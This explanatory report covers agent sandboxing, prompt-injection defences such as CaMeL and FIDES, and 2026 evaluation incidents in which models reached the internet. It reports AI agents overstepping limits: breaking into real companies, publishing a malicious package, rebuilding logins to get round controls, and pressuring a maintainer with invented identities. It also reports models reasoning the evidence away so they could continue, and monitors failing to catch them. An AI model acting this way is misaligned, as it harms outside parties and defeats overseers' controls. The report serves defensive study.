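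All 25 runs used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably that attack worked, not how often such attacks would succeed in general. But the cause of the failure applies beyond that prompt. The instruction came from the real user, in the usual place for instructions, so a classifier built to detect departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic thought a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

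Only limits on the environment would have helped. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials file would have left Claude with nothing to send, and an egress control that refused the outside address would have kept the credentials on the computer. Neither limit depends on anyone recognising the request as an attack.

Claude Code's default settings would not guarantee either protection. Sandboxed commands can usually read credential files, and in manual mode Claude Code asks the user whether to allow a connection to an unfamiliar domain. A user who already believes the task is legitimate may well say yes. Claude Code's optional strict allowlist refuses the connection without asking.

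### What an allowlist entry grants

Data can also leave through a destination that the allowlist permits. Cowork had to contact one of Anthropic's own services to work, so that service was on the allowlist. The service offered functions that the designers had not considered when they approved it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude use one of these functions to send out the user's files. As designed, the proxy let the traffic through because its destination was on the allowlist.

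Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capabilities, because the entry permits every function reachable through that domain. A list of ten domains with fifty functions each grants five hundred permissions, though the person who approved it may have had ten in mind. A service's owner can also add functions later, and the existing list will permit those too.

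Large shared services are especially hard to handle safely. Claude Code's sandbox documentation warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak, since anyone can have an account there. But companies can't block these services, because agents need them for legitimate work.

Cowork's proxy used to allow any request to the service's address. Anthropic repaired this by also requiring each request to carry a token from the user's own session. The proxy still cannot distinguish requests that began with the user from those that began with text in a document. CaMeL, a research design, addresses this problem by tracking where data came from.

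The failed component was a proxy Anthropic had written itself. The virtual machines and other standard isolation tools, which other people had already attacked for many years, held up in all three products. Agents put extra pressure on new components. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task, and in 2026 models also reached the internet from several test environments.

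### The costs of isolation

Many companies install software that monitors their employees' laptops for signs of an intruder. This software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that contains Claude also blocks the software. Security teams complained that the virtual machine, a structural safeguard, had weakened their ability to detect intruders.

Administrators can export Anthropic's event logs, but retrieving a record afterwards is slower than watching live. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, in June 2026 companies' audit logs and the Compliance API, which they use to collect records, did not yet include Cowork's activity. The Compliance API covered it by October, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that security software on the laptop still can't see inside the sandbox.

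The virtual machine also made Cowork fragile. If the virtual machine failed to start, nothing worked, and Claude could not explain the error because the agent loop ran inside it. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved out local connectors, which are programs that link Claude to other software, partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and some had to communicate with other programs on the computer.

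Anthropic considers that moving the loop weakens security only minimally, since the virtual machine still confines any code that Claude writes. But the loop also reads and writes files and fetches web pages, now directly on the user's computer. An ordinary permission program, rather than the virtual machine, keeps those actions within the selected folders, so that program is now part of the trusted computing base. The change was probably right for a product that has to be usable, but it lost some of the simplicity that made the first version attractive.

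Most new Cowork sessions now run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. All traffic leaves through a proxy outside the sandbox, and the login tokens for connected services never enter it. This restores much of the separation, and a broken virtual machine on a laptop no longer affects these sessions. But any local files the agent opens go to Anthropic's servers for processing.

### Policy that the agent cannot reach

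Microsoft reached a similar design after its agent bypassed its controls without an attacker's involvement. The first version of the Azure SRE Agent kept the control software on the same machine as the code the agent wrote. When its short-lived GitHub token expired in an early test, the agent read the control software's source code, rebuilt the login procedure from it, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later. In another test, it could not read a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

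Microsoft concluded that a control, such as a program that inspects commands, offers little protection if the agent can edit it or shut it down. The company now runs the agent's code in a small, dedicated virtual machine. The programs that set policy, issue credentials and decide what data may leave run outside that machine. The network blocks every destination they have not approved, so if the agent tries to send a screenshot to a stranger's website, the connection fails.

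Marc Brooker makes the general case for this arrangement in *Agent Safety is a Box*. Brooker works on agents at Amazon Web Services, which sells tools for building such boxes, but the argument doesn't depend on the product. People use agents for their ability to find their own way around obstacles, and a rule inside the agent has to restrain that same ability. Brooker would leave the agent's reasoning unrestricted and limit its actions by sending each one through a single gateway that applies fixed rules.

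Fixed rules also make it possible to calculate the worst case without knowing how an attack works. Suppose the gateway allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. If a shop has 1,000 orders averaging $40, a completely hijacked agent can refund at most $40,000.

The calculation is only as good as the rule it applies. The sample policy Brooker gives allows a particular agent to issue refunds of less than $500. On its own, the policy limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so the agent could issue 1,000 refunds of $499, for a total of $499,000. The policy also can't identify which customers deserve a refund.

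Many rules are harder to turn into a control than a spending cap. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written into Claude Code's standing instructions, and estimated that at most about 17% had a matching built-in control. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, but a permission rule checks only the command or the file's location. Rules without a matching control are dispositional safeguards unless somebody builds one for them.

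Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that looked for another way after a refusal. This helps if the refusal applied only to the method, but is unwelcome if it applied to the whole idea. Microsoft found that its agent could bypass the check on one blocked action by using a different tool. Limiting the effect, for example by making a database read-only, covers both routes.

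Even a sound boundary allows bad actions if the agent has permission to take them. Microsoft's agent had instructions to shut down certain virtual machines after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent recalled an earlier case in which shutting down had been safe and went ahead. Neither the sandbox nor the credential system stopped it, because it had permission to shut the machines down. A gateway that required evidence of all five checks would have blocked the shutdown.

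Microsoft currently lets the agent read on its own, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions outright. It is building a separate guard to approve low-risk changes automatically, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design.

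## CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but prompt injection often needs only the access the agent is supposed to have. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells an AI assistant to forward all of its owner's mail to a third party. The assistant has to read and send email to be useful, so a sandbox that lets it do its job also lets it carry out the attack.

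Prompt injection exploits the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in language models. In *direct* prompt injection, the user types the malicious instruction. In *indirect* prompt injection, an attacker leaves it in an email, a web page, a calendar entry or a database, and the agent reads it while working for an honest user. The attacker only needs a way to get text in front of the agent, not access to the user's computer.

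Many defences try to help the model ignore such text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. Without a defence, 57.7% of attacks succeeded. Putting special characters around untrusted text lowered this to 41.7%, and repeating the user's request lowered it to 27.8%. A program that looked for injections lowered it to 8.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 83.0% to 41.5%.

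Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They accepted that an injection may fool any model that reads it, and built the system so that a fooled model cannot choose the agent's actions.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL extends the *dual LLM pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

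1. A model called the *planner* sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. It sees no emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that fixes which tools to call and in what order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It keeps the results in variables whose contents the planner never reads.
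3. Where the task requires understanding a piece of text, the program passes the text to a *quarantined model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

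CaMeL's designers call the labels capabilities, although they are tags on data and not tokens that grant access.

A value computed from two others inherits both labels. Its sources are the union of theirs, and its readers are the intersection:

sources(x, y) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

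Separating the two models would not be enough without the labels. The quarantined model can't make the agent send an extra email, but it can return the wrong address, which the program will then use.

### Sending the notes to Bob

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the meeting notes to the address Bob gave". Bob posted his address in a project channel where some outside contractors can also write. The planner might produce this program:

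```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
posts   = read_channel("project")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address did Bob give?", posts, EmailAddress)
send_email(to=address, body=notes)
```

As the first three lines run, the interpreter attaches these labels:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The user's own files | The user, bob@firm.example, carol@firm.example |
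| posts | The project channel, untrusted | Members of the channel |
| address | The project channel, through the quarantined model, untrusted | Members of the channel |

Under the policy for sending email, the interpreter allows the call only if every recipient is a permitted reader of the body. Bob's real address is among the permitted readers of the notes, so the email goes out.

Suppose an attacker takes over a contractor's account and posts that Bob's address is now bob@rival.example and that the assistant should also forward the payroll file. Even if the quarantined model accepts all of this, CaMeL blocks both attempts without a person or program having to recognise the post as an attack. The payroll request has no effect because the model can return only an email address and the program has no line that opens the payroll file. The planted address is a valid email address, so the third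 line accepts it, but the interpreter refuses the call on the fourth line because bob@rival.example is not among the readers of the notes.

The result depends on the policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a stricter rule that forbids direct messages to any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. That rule would also block messages to the planted address, but it would block messages to Bob's real address too, since both came from the same channel. Under the readers rule, the interpreter would refuse an honest request if Bob wanted the notes at his personal address, and it would allow the attack if somebody had earlier shared the notes with everyone at rival.example.

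### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee in two parts. The first, *control-flow integrity*, means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call. With the policies switched off, only control-flow integrity remains.

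The trusted computing base includes the interpreter, the policies, and the code that labels data as it arrives. The user's request must also be trustworthy. If a user pastes in an attacker's prompt, as an Anthropic employee did in the exercise described earlier, the planner writes the theft into the program, and only a policy can stop it.

False content can pass through a permitted action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email today's schedule to the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a step, but it can rewrite the schedule however the attacker likes. A label records where a sentence came from, so a false sentence from a permitted source has the same label as a true one.

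The plan itself can also give untrusted text too much control. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. With the policies off, an attack succeeded. The agent met the definition of control-flow integrity because it never left its plan, but this gave very little protection in this case.

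Information can leak through side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing. For example, if a program contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the visits. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's designers examined leaks through conditional requests, errors and timing. They added a strict mode in which actions inside a condition inherit the condition's label, and they gave programs no access to a clock.

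Garby and colleagues still found gaps. In a simplified version of one, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is below some threshold. When the balance is high, the second assignment never runs, so the interpreter never marks the variable as depending on a secret. The program then sends an email if "rich" is true. The policy allows the email, and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

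Retries leave another gap. When a policy blocks a program, software outside the interpreter lets the planner try again, and nothing tracks the information that software receives. Each attempt reveals one bit, whether the policy blocked it, so twenty attempts could reveal a six-digit number (2²⁰ is just over a million).

An outside attacker would struggle to use either gap because the attacker doesn't write the program. The gaps matter much more if the planner itself has harmful aims, because it could deliberately write code that leaks information. Control-flow integrity offers no protection against such a planner, since the planner decides the control flow, so only the policies would still restrict it.

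Someone also has to write the policies. Each policy checks a single tool call, so it can't easily express a rule such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, adds a check for such rules before any tool runs. It converts the program into a simplified map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. It sends any such path back to the planner, which rewrites the program.

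### Results on AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compare CaMeL's published results with their own test of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) includes a separate run of CaMeL on the whole benchmark, and Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks.

| Test | Setting | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | No defence, GPT-4o | 83.0% | 57.7% |
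| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | CaMeL, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 29 of 97 (29.9%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2, banking only | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2, banking only | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |

All three groups were presenting rival designs, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the exact share of completed tasks is uncertain. It is clear, though, that CaMeL stopped every attack when its policies were on and made the agent considerably less useful. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually charge by the token. Under attack, however, CaMeL completed more tasks than the undefended agent (54.5%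 versus 50.0%).

Some tasks fail because the planner has to commit to a program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can open a file, notice that it needs another one, and fetch it. CaMeL's planner has to anticipate that need and know each tool's output format in advance. Other tasks fail because a policy blocks a legitimate request. Several banking tasks ask the agent to make a payment using details from a file, and a strict policy doesn't allow data from an untrusted file to determine a payment.

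Better planners reduce the first problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies switched on. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The perfect security scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Garby and colleagues paired each banking task with nine attacks, and in 97 of the 144 pairs the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a program written for that task. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also reduced the attack success rate to 0%, using a model that removes suspicious text from tool results, and their agent completed 74.1% of tasks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, even an undefended system using GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks.

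If a filter can match CaMeL's score and complete more tasks, the case for CaMeL rests mostly on how it works, as it does for security keys. Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves consider the benchmark's attacks weak, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods got past every frontier model tested. A filter has to detect each new attack, whereas CaMeL's interpreter would block bob@rival.example however the attacker worded the post.

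### FIDES and simpler patterns

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed by Microsoft researchers. *Information-flow control* means labelling data and restricting where it can go. FIDES uses labels much like CaMeL's, but its planner works one step at a time instead of writing a whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

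The planner sometimes needs information about the data before it can choose the next step, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A quarantined model can answer with a yes or no, and FIDES records in the label that the answer carries only one bit. An attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit, so a policy can accept the answer where it would refuse free text, although the attacker may still be able to change a no to a yes.

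When FIDES ran on GPT-4o with its policies on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real success. With the policies off, 21 real attacks succeeded. FIDES with policies completed about 52% of the 97 tasks on average, compared with 82% for an ordinary agent without them, a drop close to CaMeL's. Using o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The guarantee covers data that passes directly from one tool to another, but not what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the tool calls or the size of the messages.

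Many agents do a narrow job and don't need a design as complex as CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six simpler patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
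| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, a yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | The planner refers to untrusted values by name without seeing them | Change those values |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values that the program uses |
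| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion |

A customer service agent that only chooses which help page to show can use the action selector, which needs few resources and is very hard to subvert. The action selector would be useless for an agent that organises somebody's inbox.

Two designs from 2026 try to make the labels more dependable. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* moves the check to before the program runs. The agent writes code in Scala, and the compiler rejects any code that could print classified data, save it to a file or send it over the network. Garby and colleagues built a new language, LLMbda, with a machine-checked proof that labelled secrets can't affect public outputs. The proof doesn't cover what someone could learn from a program's failure to finish.

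Tests of all these systems used research code and simulated accounts. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has a related feature, single-use handles, but each handle restricts one credential, while labels follow every piece of data.

### When one agent instructs another

Large tasks increasingly involve several agents, with one coordinating the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies enabled, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email those details to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed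 the details out.

Each agent had kept to its own plan, but the system as a whole had not, because untrusted text was treated as trusted once it passed from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, splits each request into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner never sees the contents of the variables. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

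### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They are harder to protect because a policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click's position doesn't show whether it will close a window or delete an account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts CaMeL to these agents without using any policies.

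The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program with branches for what might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie banner. A quarantined model then looks at the screen to determine which branch applies. These programs average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo.

The researchers took 109 tasks that an undefended agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete. With their version of CaMeL, the agent completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts, but a user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked. It used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. FIDES reached similar completion rates in a related test, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens because it consults the planner again at every step.

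An attacker can't add actions to the program but can trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it because its program had a branch for closing cookie banners. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code caught simple versions of the trick but missed others. An advertisement with specially altered pixels also got past a second model that checked the first one's work. Without policies, protection against branch steering relies on detection, which can miss attacks.

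### Whether approval fatigue comes back

CaMeL can ask the user to confirm a data flow that breaks a policy, instead of refusing it. Strict policies could produce so many of these questions that approval fatigue returns. In Garby and colleagues' banking test, switching the policies on reduced completed runs from 32 to 18 out of 48. If CaMeL had asked the user in those 14 cases, roughly three runs in ten would have stopped for at least one approval.

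*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests asking the user for approval less often by letting an agent read non-sensitive data freely, requiring a quick confirmation before it changes the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outgoing email. An agent that mainly handles payments would still ask constantly.

Garby and colleagues instead let the planner write exceptions into the program before the agent reads any data. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the planner can write an exception that allows the payment details to come from that bill. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with exceptions and 30 without them. Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

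These exceptions spare the user the questions, but they let a model make the decision, and nothing stops the planner from making too many exceptions. In Garby and colleagues' design, an exception can at least be limited to which data to trust, so that it can't also release a secret.

Asking users better questions might also help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracking data flows could make human checks more effective, although they did not test this. In the example with Bob, the prompt could show that the new address came from the project channel and that its owner has no access to the notes. This is much easier to judge than a shell command, though a user who expects Bob to change jobs might still approve the request.

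For the most sensitive data, a company can have the policy refuse instead of asking the user. A user who wants to send the notes to Bob's new address would first have to share the file with that address, in a separate step that the agent cannot perform. An attacker could still persuade the user to do this, but a planted post that only the agent reads would not get the notes sent.

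## The AI test environments that let models reach the internet in 2026

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test how well it can hack to help decide which safeguards it needs. A common test is the *capture-the-flag* exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The instructions don't specify how.

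Companies switch off a released model's hacking classifiers for this test because they would learn very little about the model with the classifiers running. When Anthropic later ran the classifiers from its public models on three of its exercises, they were all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions announced an attack. Anthropic also ran these tests without its usual monitoring for misuse. The models kept their safety training, but that only shapes what a model is inclined to do, so the isolation of the test environment was the only firm limit on what they could reach.

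Hacking tests are also a bad place to rely on a model's restraint. They reward persistence and finding ways around obstacles, and companies run them many thousands of times, so even rare behaviour will turn up.

### An internet connection nobody knew about

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a problem with its own tests. In six of the runs, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic counts these as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same organisation. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it first managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

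Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta and OpenAI also got into outside organisations' systems during tests with Irregular.

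The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that their targets were real.

| Model | What it did outside the test | How it responded to the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real, and carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, decided that it was simulated, and carried on |
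| An internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded late in the run that the target was real, and stopped |

Opus 4.7's victim was a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks invented names against real ones, but the check missed this little-known domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one.

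Mythos 5 noted early that publishing its package would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The public registry's security systems removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to inspect them.

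In its first search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a group of them. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in that group. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs in four incidents, the oldest of which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

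### Whether the models were simply misinformed

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because Claude had been told that its environment was simulated and had acted accordingly. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in a longer assessment. It now also blamed the models' recklessness and their biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

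The evidence comes mostly from replaying parts of the runs. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so for only about 1%.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time. It gave up its original route to publishing only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

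The research model's decision to stop, which had seemed the most encouraging part of the July account, may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most replays. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. These test runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

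Newer models do better, but not well enough to replace technical containment. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly said the environment was fake.

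Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was blocked, and another without them. Employees found the second more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers releasing it a mistake.

### An open door and a flawed wall

OpenAI's (2026) test environment allowed network access only through a program that supplied software packages. A previously unknown flaw in that program let models reach the internet and attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

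Anthropic's environment had an open internet connection, while OpenAI's blocked ordinary connections but had a flaw in its isolation, so the two need different repairs. A short script that tried to contact an outside website before each test would very likely have found Anthropic's problem, and closing the connection would have fixed it. In OpenAI's environment, the same script would have failed to connect, and the operators would have wrongly concluded that the environment was isolated.

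When a containment barrier has a flaw, the remedy is a smaller trusted computing base or a second barrier that holds if the first fails. OpenAI's package program was part of that base even though it only delivered software. Removing it and installing all software in advance would have closed the path to the internet, but the model could not then have fetched tools that nobody expected it to need.

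### The UK test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet. The agents needed to download tools, and the institute wanted to see what they could do under the same conditions as a human attacker.

The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

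In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

The agents' activity began on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran, and its general security monitoring did not pick up unusual traffic until 28 July, three days later. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

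Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems. This structural guarantee held throughout, and no agent tried to break out. But the answer to the first of the five questions, what exactly cannot happen, was only that an agent could not reach those systems, and nothing in the design protected strangers on the internet.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also building finer network controls for its simulated networks, like those it already used in all its other evaluations. A server that offers only approved tools would meet the need for downloads, but a roughly similar component failed at OpenAI. Irregular argues that some tests need a real connection because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate the danger.

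### The new rules for evaluators

On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes to the company's own tests, along with practices for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards.

| Measure | Kind of safeguard | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No internet by default; the test may contact only the service that runs the model | Structural | Correct settings and sound isolation software |
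| API keys stay outside the test environment | Structural against copying | The program outside that holds the keys |
| Testers verify the isolation before each evaluation | Detective, unless a failed check prevents the test from starting | How thorough the check is, and whether anyone can skip it |
| Stronger isolation for Anthropic's own high-risk tests | Structural | Fewer flaws in the stronger barrier |
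| Real-time monitors that can end a run | Detective | Recognising a violation |
| Prompts that state what is in and out of scope | Dispositional | The model following them |

Verification would have made the most difference to Anthropic's incidents, but it is the hardest safeguard to classify because Anthropic's rule requires the check without specifying whether a person or a program performs it. If an employee has to look at the settings and tick a box, the safeguard works only as long as that person pays attention, and approval fatigue applies to checklists as well as to commands. A program could instead try to get out of the environment and prevent the test from starting unless every attempt fails. That system fails closed, and the program only has to find out whether a connection works.

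Checking the environment once at the start is also not enough, since one evaluation can include thousands of runs. Irregular wants testers to revalidate the environment before every run, because set-ups change and people keep registering new domain names. An invented company name that was safe at the first check may belong to somebody a few months later.

To find flaws in the sandbox itself, Anthropic recommends a more demanding exercise in which the model being tested looks for weaknesses before the real test, first by reading the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. Testers should run this exercise without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Using the same model makes sense because the sandbox has to contain that model. But Anderson's warning about failed break-in attempts still applies, and testers also depend on the model to try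 hard and report what it finds.

The original test prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. This statement did not forbid Claude from using the internet, so it was not even a dispositional safeguard. Because it was false, it also gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as telling the model not to access the internet. It also wants them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot finish a task as intended tend to look for other ways. In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

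### What the monitors would have caught

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the summer's incidents shared a lack of monitoring. He distinguishes between OpenAI's escape, the accidental connections at Anthropic and Meta, and the UK institute's deliberate connection.

Monitoring would have shortened these incidents, but the bad runs are hard to find. According to Irregular, such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary security software is little help because the model is supposed to be attacking something, so nearly everything it does looks suspicious. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Reviewing a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have missed all six bad ones slightly more than half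 the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

Anthropic tested several existing monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers from public models | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 55% of actions blocked | 66% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
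| Review of transcripts afterwards | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | About 1% of actions flagged | Incident flagged, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The classifiers did best, but they would also have stopped every legitimate exercise. The monitor used in the later review missed the most serious incident because it accepted the repeated claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the same monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Auto mode's designers had already withheld the agent's explanations from the reviewer for this reason.

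Anthropic's new real-time monitor for its own tests looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but this result is less impressive because Anthropic built the monitor after studying them.

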